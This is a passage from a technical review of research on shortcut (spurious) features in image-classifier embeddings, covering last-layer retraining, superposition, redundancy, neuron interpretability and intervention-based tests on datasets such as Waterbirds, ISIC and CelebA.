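Darbinyan and colleagues suspected that bird and background were mixed linearly, in which case a suitable change of axes should separate them. They trained an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder were both linear. The encoder turns the embedding z into three shorter lists: z_y for the class, z_c for the background, and z_n for everything else that the decoder needs to reconstruct z. Training minimises

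error in predicting the class from z_y + error in predicting the background from z_c + 10 ‖ẑ − z‖ + 50 HSIC(z_y, z_c)

Here ẑ is the reconstruction, and HSIC measures how strongly two lists depend on each other. The last term therefore pushes information about the background out of the class part.

Class and background are strongly correlated in the ordinary training set, so with this term the encoder could make the two lists independent only by discarding information it should keep. The researchers therefore repeated pictures from the small groups until all four groups were the same size.

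The table shows worst-group accuracy at each step, with the number of selected dimensions in brackets.

| Input to the classifier | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Highest-scoring dimensions | 67.7% (100) | 88.0% (350) | 88.6% (700) |
| The same after rotation | 55.8% (300) | 85.6% (350) | 89.2% (700) |
| Autoencoder's class part | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
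| 20 principal components of the class part | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| All dimensions, balanced training data | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

The autoencoder improved most on selection in ResNet-50 and DINOv2. In DINOv2, selecting dimensions did not help, but the class part came within about one point of the classifier trained on balanced data, so bird and background were largely separable in this embedding, though not along its own axes. For RegNetY, the class part did no better than selection. Darbinyan and colleagues take this as a sign that RegNetY's dimensions were already fairly well separated.

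The class part, z_y, still contained some background information, which principal components helped to remove. To isolate the bird, the encoder has to shrink directions that represent other things, so most of the remaining variance in z_y should come from the bird. Applying the same method to the original ResNet-50 embedding lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%, because its leading components usually contain the background as well.

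Separation accounts for only part of the improvement. A classifier that used all three parts of ResNet-50's encoding was 6 points better than one that used the original embedding, although a lossless linear transformation should have made almost no difference. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder lost some information, which happened to include part of the background.

The 82.9% in the last row of the table is not a limit on what the embedding contains, although it is called an upper bound. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% with a new last layer on an ImageNet network. The lower figure probably reflects the choice of classifier, which had no penalty on large weights, and it varied by about 4 points between runs.

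### What last-layer retraining can show

The autoencoder needs a group label for every training picture. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues' method of refitting only the last layer, needs group labels only for a small set of pictures held out from training. It discards some of these until every group is the same size, then fits the new layer to the rest. On Waterbirds, a balanced set of 532 validation pictures is enough to raise worst-group accuracy above 90%. The embedding must therefore already contain information about the bird that a weighted sum of its dimensions can extract.

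The new layer could be ignoring dimensions for water, but a weighted sum can also cancel out the background when every dimension mixes bird and background. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, a and b. The first increases by 1 for a waterbird and by 1 for water. The second starts at 1, increases by 1 for a waterbird and decreases by 1 for water. Their sum increases by 2 for a waterbird and doesn't change for water.

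| Picture | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Waterbird on water | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Dimension a has the same value for a landbird on water and a waterbird on land, and dimension b has the same value for a landbird on land and a waterbird on water, so switching off either one makes some birds impossible to classify. But a + b is always 1 for landbirds and 3 for waterbirds, so DFR would solve the task perfectly by giving both dimensions the same weight, which no method that only keeps or removes whole dimensions could do.

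DFR with an L1 penalty gives a hint about the axes. Without a penalty, a linear classifier can make the same predictions after any rotation of the embedding. An L1 penalty favours solutions that use few dimensions, so how well it works depends on the axes. The 5 points that Kirichenko and colleagues gained from the penalty would make sense if a small share of the dimensions contained most of the information about the bird. But a penalty can also help by preventing the classifier from fitting noise in 500 pictures. Repeating the experiment with a rotated embedding would show whether the axes were the reason for the gain.

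### Dimensions that switch from the lesion to the bandage

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined which dimensions DFR keeps on Waterbirds and on the ISIC photographs of skin tumours, where only benign cases show coloured bandages. On average, the new last layer gave a weight of zero to 65% of the dimensions on Waterbirds and 96% on ISIC. With a ResNet-50, this leaves about 700 dimensions on Waterbirds and 80 on ISIC.

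Le and colleagues then looked at heatmaps for single dimensions in the ISIC network and found three kinds:

- Shortcut-only dimensions responded to the bandage, or to irrelevant things such as healthy skin and the edges of the photograph. The researchers looked for these among the dimensions with a weight of zero.
- Object-only dimensions responded to the lesion even when a bandage was present. They had large weights after retraining.
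- Mixed dimensions responded to the lesion if there was no bandage, but to the bandage if there was one. DFR kept some of these.

A dimension that seems to respond to the lesion in photographs without a bandage, but mainly to the bandage when there is one, is hard to deal with. Removing it would discard useful evidence, but keeping it leaves the classifier partly dependent on the shortcut. If the response to the lesion really disappears when a bandage is present, the dimension isn't a linear mixture of the two responses, and a linear change of axes couldn't fully separate them. However, the response to the lesion could also be unchanged and only look weak because the heatmaps are rescaled and the response to the bandage is stronger. Plotting the raw values would distinguish the two cases.

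Le and colleagues show examples but don't report how many dimensions of each kind they found. A weight of zero is also weak evidence that a dimension is a shortcut, because when several dimensions carry the same information about the lesion, an L1 penalty can keep one and set the others' weights to zero.

The accuracies for each group raise another doubt.

| Group in ISIC | Before DFR | After DFR |
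|---|---|---|
| Benign, no bandage | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with bandage | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no bandage | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with bandage | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report accuracy for the group that was worst at the start, which rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. After retraining, the worst group was benign tumours without a bandage, so worst-group accuracy, as usually defined, rose only to 77.7%.

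Before DFR, a bandage made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant tumours, so the network's low accuracy on them may be due more to how few malignant cases were in the training set (about 12%) than to the bandage. After DFR, the classifier was more accurate when a bandage was present, by 13 points for malignant tumours and 18 for benign ones. The researchers had no real photographs of malignant tumours with bandages, so they had pasted bandages into some photographs of malignant tumours. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted bandages from real ones, which would be another shortcut. This would fit their conclusion that DFR does not remove all dependence on the bandage, but the possibility makes the experiment a poor measure of how well the original embedding separates bandage and lesion.

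### Why refitting the last layer works

Last-layer retraining sometimes improved worst-group accuracy even when the data used for retraining seemed as unbalanced as the original training set. This was puzzling because the new layer should have learned the same shortcut. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigated two explanations on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

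Their first hypothesis combined two known effects. In neural collapse, long training pulls the embeddings of each class towards the class average, which mostly reflects the large groups. The embeddings of images the network has not seen stay more spread out. Refitting on these might then find the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples, and this boundary might rely less on the shortcut.

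Neither part of the hypothesis held up. Hill and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them, which should approach zero as the embeddings collapse. The ratio stayed well above zero after more than three times the usual training. The refitted layer also approached the maximum-margin boundary slowly and had not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps. On Waterbirds, the correlation between a group's margin and its test accuracy was only about 0.28.

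Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, the size of the small groups divided by the size of the large ones, from 0.05 to 1. They set it separately for the original training and the refitting, and kept the amount of data constant. Refitting generally helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and did harm when they were less balanced. Worst-group accuracy after refitting was close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio, with an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and one of the text datasets.

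Earlier successes without group labels fit this explanation, because the methods had improved the balance indirectly. One way is to draw equally from each class, which raises the share of blond men in CelebA from 0.9% to 2.9%. Automatic feature reweighting instead weights each picture in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network assigned to the correct class. With γ = 4, a picture with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Pictures with a low p are often those in which the shortcut is misleading. On Waterbirds, researchers often refit on the validation set, whose balanced backgrounds also helped NeuronTune.

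The most informative result about the embedding is that refitting the last layer on balanced data works nearly as well as training the whole network on balanced data. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that pre-trained networks keep the object information despite a strong shortcut. But it provides little evidence about individual dimensions, because Hill and colleagues used no L1 penalty and would have obtained essentially the same accuracy with a rotated embedding. They also don't establish how the refitted layer changes the influence of object and shortcut features.

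### Superposition

Researchers often explain mixed dimensions by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which one dimension responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one possible cause of polysemanticity.

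A two-dimensional example shows why superposition can work. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network could store three features along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the embedding is (1, 0). Multiplying it by each direction gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two. If the network then replaces negative values with zero, all three values are correct. If the second and third features are present together, the embedding is (−1, 0), and each gets a value of 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together.

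Shortcuts and objects occur together by definition, so a network that packed its features efficiently would tend to keep the two from interfering with each other. Each could still overlap with other features. In the example, the second dimension represents both the second and the third feature, so switching it off to remove one would also damage the other.

According to the post, polysemantic dimensions can also arise without superposition, for instance when features lie at right angles to each other but not along the axes, as with dimensions a and b in the earlier table. A change of axes can separate such features completely, but it always leaves some interference between features in superposition. The success of Darbinyan and colleagues' autoencoder suggests that most of the mixing of bird and background comes from misaligned axes rather than superposition. It does not rule out superposition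 among the many other features that the networks learned in pre-training.

### Redundancy

Selecting dimensions also becomes harder if many of them carry the same information. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers for other tasks on randomly chosen dimensions of the embeddings of ImageNet-trained networks. A random 20% of ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions gave accuracy within 5% of the full embedding's on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Different random picks gave very similar results, so the information was spread over the whole embedding rather than concentrated in a few dimensions.

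The next table shows the share of dimensions that Nanda and colleagues could discard at random and still keep 90% of the full accuracy.

| Network | Dimensions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S/16) | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

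Redundancy depends on the task. CIFAR-100 and Flowers have about 100 classes each, compared with 10 in CIFAR-10 and 37 in Pets, which may be why they need more dimensions. Redundancy fell considerably in networks trained with narrower embeddings.

Using k random dimensions gave similar accuracy to using the first k principal components, once k was large enough. A large enough random set of dimensions therefore captures most of the variation that any set of that size could, which would be impossible if each dimension held a separate piece of information.

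If the background is encoded as redundantly as the classes were in these tasks, switching off the ten dimensions that respond to it most clearly will leave many weaker traces, which a refitted last layer can combine. The results also mean that if accuracy hardly falls when a method switches off half of the embedding, this does not show that the method chose the right half. NeuronTune's experiments therefore need a random control, which they lack.

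The problem may be worse in adversarially robust networks, which Singla and Feizi used for their visualisations, as did Neuhaus and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues found much more redundancy in a ResNet-50 trained with the same limit on image changes that Singla and Feizi used (ρ = 3) than in an ordinary one. A random 10% of the robust network's dimensions had a similarity of more than 0.9 to the full embedding, on a scale where 1 is identical. This might help explain why several of a class's top dimensions in Salient ImageNet showed the same photographs.

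Nanda and colleagues did not measure shortcuts, and average accuracy could hide a difference between shortcuts and objects. They warn that using fewer dimensions can widen the accuracy gap between classes. Small groups, such as waterbirds on land, could likewise lose more accuracy than others if recognising the bird takes finer detail than recognising the background.

### The case for single neurons

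In 2026, several studies argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the broadest argument and presents its main claim as a working hypothesis. Part of the essay concerns InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers had found famous examples of polysemantic neurons, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

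When Cammarata and others first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata later retrained it with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of these neurons easy to interpret. The neurons were also easy to interpret in versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds, whereas superposition would predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

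Cammarata also disputes the original evidence for superposition. In one well-known circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata sees this as ordinary generalisation because no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons.

The other evidence comes from language models and concerns the neurons in each layer's MLP block. Each neuron calculates an activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer.

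- Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92% of the activations in a related model's expert blocks to zero for each input. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.
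- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the units of sparse autoencoders do.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

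Shone and Dunlap illustrate the difference with a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the name "John". A researcher who looked only at the inputs would call this neuron polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, tested 23 language models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, for instance 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model compared with 37.9% in the smallest. But they needed about twenty times as many neurons, so a full explanation of a single prediction became longer.

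### Whether this applies to image embeddings

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression similar to superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. The reasons include the greater need for compression in the residual stream and the excessive interference that superposition everywhere would cause. The embedding of a vision transformer such as DINOv2 comes from the residual stream, so its dimensions could each mix several features even if every MLP neuron represented only one.

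This distinction fits the results of Darbinyan and colleagues, who note that activation functions applied to each unit separately give the original axes a special role. ResNet-50 and RegNetY apply such a function, ReLU, just before averaging their last grid of values into the embedding. In both networks, the original axes separated bird and background better than random ones. DINOv2 has no such step between the residual stream and the embedding, and its axes were hardly better than random ones. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three networks, which also differ in size and training data.

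Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 is more directly relevant, because InceptionV1's last layer of neurons feeds the class scores much as ResNet-50's embedding does. But the original version of that layer was almost unreadable, so the result depends on the architecture. Similarly, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in the embeddings of AlexNet, another early network, principal components reflected the network's behaviour more accurately than single dimensions did and were easier for people to understand. ResNet-50 is newer than both networks, but its mixed results on Waterbirds suggest that its embedding lies somewhere between these extremes.

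A dimension that is easy to interpret may still combine an object with its shortcut. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria for saying that a unit has a single meaning: it may respond to a coherent set of inputs, fit a short description, or play a single causal role in the computation. A unit can meet one of these criteria without meeting another. If a dimension responds to ducks and to lakes, its top images would be coherent because nearly all of them would show ducks on lakes, and "duck on a lake" would describe them well. Someone counting interpretable neurons could reasonably include it, but someone who wants to remove the lake and keep the duck would find it as mixed as the dimension for lesions and bandages.

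Waterbirds allows a more direct test, because a researcher can paste the same bird onto both land and water backgrounds. The change in a dimension's activation between the two pictures measures its response to the background, and swapping the bird while keeping the background measures its response to the bird. Repeating this for all 2,048 dimensions would show what share respond to the background, the bird or both, which Le and colleagues' examples don't establish. It would also show whether the response to a bird depends on the background, a dependence that no linear change of axes could remove.

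## Whether the model uses what a dimension encodes

Pasting the same bird onto land and water would show what each dimension responds to, but not whether the network's predictions depend on it. Pictures and heatmaps have the same limit, because they only show how an image affects an activation. A network can encode water without using it to choose a class, so a dimension for water is a shortcut only if its activation also affects the prediction.

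### Information that is present but unused

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, pointed out that networks may encode a patient's race or sex, and that it was unclear how to establish whether they use this information. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the two things separately for 24 patient attributes, ten X-ray findings and six networks:

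1. Train a linear classifier to decode the attribute from the embedding.
2. Predict the embedding from the attribute by linear regression, and subtract the prediction. For an attribute with two values, this removes most of the difference between the two groups' average embeddings.
3. Fit a new linear classifier for the finding, such as fluid in the lungs, and compare its AUC with that of a classifier fitted to the original embedding.

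| Attribute | AUC for decoding it | Loss of AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to decode, but removing it made almost no difference. The loss from removing an attribute depended much less on how easily it could be decoded than on how strongly it was associated with the finding among the patients, and the strength of this association explained about half of the variance in the loss.

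Two features of the method limit this conclusion. The subtraction removes only linear information, and a small nonlinear network could still decode sex from what remained with an AUC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues also fitted a new classifier after each removal, and this classifier could use other evidence in place of the lost information. The results therefore show what information a linear classifier needs, but an existing classifier may use more than that.

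A network can also use information that a linear classifier cannot reliably decode. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The network has a list of numbers for each image patch and one additional list, the CLS token, from which it computes the class scores. They used activation patching, which copies activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, copying the list for a single shape could change the predicted count from 1 to 2, although a linear classifier could not reliably decode the count from such lists. In the final layers, the classifier could decode the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the lists no longer had any effect. The lack of effect is partly due to the architecture, because information in a patch's list cannot affect the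 prediction unless it reaches the CLS token.

### Interventions and their controls

An intervention changes the activations to measure the effect on the output. The simplest one sets a dimension to zero, as NeuronTune does. Projection removes a direction that combines many dimensions. Restoration replaces activations with those from a clean copy of the same image, such as an X-ray without its text label. This keeps the values realistic but requires a copy that is otherwise identical.

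A fair test repeats the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen units, preferably with changes of the same size. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders on a toy model, also measures how selective the effect is. Its ablation specificity is the change in the intended output divided by the average change in all other outputs. If removing a unit for water lowers the water output by 0.8 and the others by 0.02 on average, the specificity is 40. A value near 1 means the intervention changes the intended output about as much as it changes the others on average.

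A unit may matter even if intervening on it has no effect, because redundancy can hide its role. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns of this in experiments that remove one unit at a time. A strong response does not reliably show that a unit matters either. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that a unit's preference for one class poorly predicted how much its removal mattered, with no relationship at all in later layers.

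The choice of layer matters too. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared images with copies from which they had removed a visual cue, such as the background. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, and calculated the share of the cue's effect that this undid:

share undone = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

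Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 5.6, it undoes 80% of the cue's effect. If replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, it undoes 10%. Wang and Lu found in several datasets and architectures that replacement undoes less of the effect at later layers. This happens because information about the cue spreads to other locations. An intervention that fails at a late layer may therefore have come too late to remove a cue that the network still uses.

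### "Fishing" and "pink" in satellite images

Bai and colleagues, who developed Describe-and-Dissect, applied it to a ResNet-50 trained to sort satellite images into ten types of land cover. The most common theme among the names it gave the 2,048 neurons in the network's last block was "fishing". They removed all the fishing neurons, and then separately those named after pink or purple.

| Neurons removed | Share of the block | Average accuracy |
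|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.26% |
| "Fishing" | 41.65% | 95.26% |
| "Pink" or "purple" | 29.74% | 24.33% |

Removing about 850 neurons left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, both on average and in every class, although someone who had read only the names might have concluded that the network relied heavily on fishing. These neurons are probably inactive on satellite images, since redundancy alone would hardly leave accuracy so exactly unchanged. Bai and colleagues included ordinary photographs among the images used to name neurons, so a name could describe a response that never occurs in the task.

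Removing the "pink" and "purple" neurons reduced accuracy to zero in six classes, including forest and pasture, but only to 88% for annual crops. Bai and colleagues call these colours spurious because they seem unrelated to land cover. The experiment shows that the network depends on these neurons, but not that the colours are spurious, because the neurons may also respond to legitimate differences in vegetation or water. Changing the colours in the images while keeping the land cover the same would be a better test.

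It also lacks a random control, and removing any 600 neurons might have done serious damage. Bai and colleagues provide such a control only for a different network, a ResNet-18 for aerial photographs of farmland. They removed 59% of one layer, choosing neurons whose names had little in common with those of other neurons, and refitted the classifier. Accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 70.0% after random removal and 71.6% with all neurons. Choosing neurons by name worked slightly better than choosing them at random, but even random removal did little harm.

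### Attention heads and text on X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the parts of a network that respond to text printed on chest X-rays. They examined attention heads, the components that determine how much information a vision transformer passes between patches. One of the 144 heads in their network placed 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of text in the corner of an X-ray. In 123 of 200 images, this head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre. They treated these 123 as annotated and the other 77 as normal.

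They then painted over the corner with the texture of the surrounding tissue. The head's attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in the annotated images and hardly changed in the normal ones, so the content of the corner influenced where the head attended.

To test whether this affected diagnoses, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off heads in a version of the network trained to classify X-rays. If the heads passed on information about the text, predictions should have changed more often for annotated images than for unannotated ones.

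| Heads switched off | Predictions changed, annotated | Predictions changed, normal |
|---|---|---|
| The most suspicious head | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| All three suspected heads | 9.8% | 11.7% |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that removing three components is not enough because many others carry the same information. This is possible, but the results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the classifier does not use the text. Painting over the text showed that the text affects attention, but did not show that attention to the text affects the diagnosis. The two additional heads were also weak choices. Their attention was concentrated on relatively few patches, but neither put more than about 9% of it on any one patch, which is similar to many ordinary heads.

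The percentages correspond to only 12 annotated and 9 normal images, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference. It also lacks a comparison with three random heads, which would show how many predictions change after any such damage. A more direct test would remove only the text from each image and count how often the diagnosis changes. If it rarely changes, there is no text shortcut to locate.

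### Neurons that respond to speckle

Radar images contain speckle, a grainy pattern that forms when echoes from many small objects interfere. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, tested whether the neurons that respond most selectively to speckle are the ones to correct. Speckle is a disturbance rather than a shortcut, but because the researchers added it to artificial scenes, they knew the correct activation of every neuron.

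Their network reconstructs hidden parts of a radar image. They measured the correlation between its reconstruction and the true scene, and calculated how much of the loss an intervention reversed:

recovery = (restored score − noisy score) / (clean score − noisy score)

For example, if speckle lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 and an intervention raises it to 0.62, the recovery is 40%.

Restoring the 36 speckle-selective neurons to their clean values made the reconstruction slightly worse (a recovery of −2.5%). Singh and Krishna then ranked the neurons in the first MLP layer by attribution, which multiplies the change that speckle causes in a neuron by how much a small change in that neuron affects the score. They compared the top 64 with other selections of the same size, using new scenes.

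| Neurons restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 64 with the highest attribution | 44.7% |
| 64 that speckle changed most | 29.1% |
| 64 chosen at random (three sets) | 0.2–5.1% |

Restoring 64 randomly chosen neurons was not enough. The values also had to come from the same scene, since equally large changes based on a different scene made the reconstruction worse. The researchers also restored the 64 neurons while keeping the 36 selective ones at their noisy values. This preserved 96.5% of the improvement, so the recovery hardly depended on correcting the neurons that had seemed most relevant.

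A list of the neurons a network uses applies only to a particular output, because the best neurons for one task may not matter for another. When Singh and Krishna used the same network to classify land cover, restoring the 64 neurons brought no clear improvement, although restoring the whole layer did.

### The ablation gap

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, test a direction in the embedding instead of single neurons. They subtract the average embedding of images without an attribute from the average of those with it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction w, which they remove from every embedding z:

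z̃ = z − (z · w) w

The last layer stays the same. For images with the attribute (R) and without it (U), they calculate the loss of accuracy, ΔAcc, as the accuracy before removal minus the accuracy after. The ablation gap is the difference between the two losses:

AblGap = |ΔAcc_R − ΔAcc_U|

Suppose removing the direction lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% on images with the attribute and raises it from 50% to 60% on images without it. The losses are 20 and −10 points, so the gap is 30. The gap would also be 30 if the two groups were swapped, so Deng and colleagues caution that the measure cannot show which group the direction had been helping. On CelebA, they found a gap of 55.5 points for a network trained by JTT, a method that trains a second time with more weight on the images misclassified the first time. Removing the direction therefore affects accuracy for men and women very differently,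 but this does not show that the network used gender as a shortcut.

They also warn that the direction can contain information about the class. In the CelebA training set, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond. A dimension that is 1 for blond hair and 0 otherwise would average 0.24 for women and 0.02 for men, even though it contains no information about gender within either class. The dimension would still form part of the "gender" direction, so removing that direction would also remove evidence of hair colour.

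The gap is easier to interpret when researchers control the attribute. Deng and colleagues added a watermark to half of the ImageNet training images and trained two networks, one with an additional penalty that pulled together the average embeddings of watermarked and unmarked images of the same class. The penalty reduced the gap from 0.161 to 0.001 and raised accuracy on the watermark test from 52.6% to 75.6%. The accuracy gain is stronger evidence than the smaller gap because it does not depend on how researchers define the direction.

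Information that a network does not use can still cause errors later. On CelebA, a network trained with Sagawa and colleagues' group method had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When Deng and colleagues kept its embedding but fitted a new last layer to the ordinary, biased training data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%. A linear classifier could decode gender from the same embedding with 92.5% accuracy. The original last layer may have made little use of this information, but refitting that layer for a new purpose could reintroduce the shortcut.

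### Concept circuits

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for shortcuts by comparing how strongly two concepts are connected in a vision transformer with how often they appear together. The concepts are units of a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but is trained to predict the outputs of the network's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its activations.

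A concept's decoder vectors describe what it adds to later layers, and its encoder vector describes what activates it. The connection from concept s to concept t is

weight(s → t) = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers between them) · (t's encoder vector)

If the decoder vectors of a feeder concept are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and the encoder vector of a hummingbird concept is (2, 0), the weight is (1.5, 1) · (2, 0) = 3. To build a general map of the network, Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by the share of cases in which both concepts are active. They then choose a concept that strongly influences the class score and sort the concepts connected to it:

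| | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| Strong connection | causal | spurious |
| Weak connection | non-discriminative | no label |

A non-discriminative concept may occur with many classes, so it barely helps the network tell them apart. In a network trained on ImageNet, the spurious concepts included graffiti for freight cars and feeders for hummingbirds, both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found by other methods.

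The labels depend on the images used to count how often concepts appear together. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, a strong connection between waterbirds and water would be labelled "causal" because the two often appear together. Chen and colleagues therefore combine images from three collections, but this helps only if the shortcut is less common in those collections than in the training set. A strong connection between concepts that rarely appear together can also result from interference, in which directions overlap without the concepts having much influence on each other. Chen and colleagues adjust the weights for this reason, but testing whether the model uses a suspected shortcut still requires an intervention.

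They did test the connections in general. For 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the ten most important concepts with their average activations. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random concepts did not lower it.

Another experiment used Waterbirds images with known backgrounds. It compared the concepts that influenced predictions on land backgrounds with those that influenced predictions on water backgrounds, and replaced every concept that appeared in only one of the two sets.

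| Intervention on CLIP | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Selected concepts | 95% | 71% |
| Same number of random concepts | 100% | 22% |

The random control shows that the choice of dimensions mattered. However, both groups in the comparison have land backgrounds. An intervention that simply made the network predict "waterbird" more often would also improve accuracy for waterbirds on land. The errors it caused would be most visible for landbirds on water, which the comparison leaves out.

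### Features that are unrelated to the class

A pattern can influence predictions without being a shortcut. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that a simple two-layer network can learn background features uncorrelated with the class, even when the object features are enough to classify every image. The network then works well on data like its training data but fails when the background changes.

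This happens because a neuron with a ReLU learns only from images that activate it. Suppose image brightness averages 0.5 for both waterbirds and landbirds. In a linear network, the two classes push a neuron's weight for brightness in opposite directions, and the effects cancel out (0.5 − 0.5 = 0). With a ReLU, if the neuron is active for nearly all waterbirds and almost no landbirds, the push from waterbirds stays at about 0.5 and the push from landbirds is close to 0. The weight for brightness therefore grows along with the weight for the bird.

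Suppose this neuron learns to compute ReLU(bird + brightness), where the bird term is 1 when a bird is present. At the usual brightness of 0.5, its activation is 1.5. If brightness falls to −1.2 in new images, the sum is −0.2 and the activation is 0, so it no longer indicates the bird, even though the bird is still there. Brightness was never a shortcut, because it did not predict the class during training.

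Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in deeper networks. When they added red borders to CIFAR-10 images, with the red unrelated to the class, the visualised features of a ResNet changed colour noticeably. This shows that the network encoded the red, but not how much the red affected its predictions.

Red in the picture of a dimension is therefore not enough to identify a shortcut, and setting the dimension to zero could remove useful object information. Zhang and colleagues suspect that pre-training on very varied images makes unrelated features combine more linearly with object features. If so, subtracting the unwanted part, as SpuFix does, would be safer than setting the whole dimension to zero, but their evidence is still preliminary.

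## Whether the findings hold across datasets and architectures

Researchers found most of the ImageNet shortcuts described so far in two adversarially robust ResNet-50s, which few people would use in practice. There is strong evidence that other networks rely on the same shortcuts, such as using feeders to recognise hummingbirds. The evidence is mixed on whether their embeddings contain a direction that matches the dimension or component found in the robust network. Hardly anyone has tested whether a single rule for selecting shortcut dimensions works for every network and dataset.

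### Adding noise to shortcuts and objects

Singla and Feizi used their masks to test whether ordinary networks depend on the shortcuts they had found in a robust one. Each mask m marks the region that one dimension responds to, with values from 0 to 1. They added random noise z to this region and measured how much a network's accuracy fell:

x* = x + σ · z · m

Here σ sets the strength of the noise. Singla and Feizi chose noise because networks trained on ImageNet have not learned to handle blacked-out regions, so black patches could lower accuracy even if they hid nothing important. At σ = 0.25, the picture was still easy to recognise.

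An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the "drake" (male duck) images correctly. Adding noise to the region of any one shortcut dimension, such as water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to the region of any one object dimension, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. The network evidently relies heavily on the surroundings to recognise drakes.

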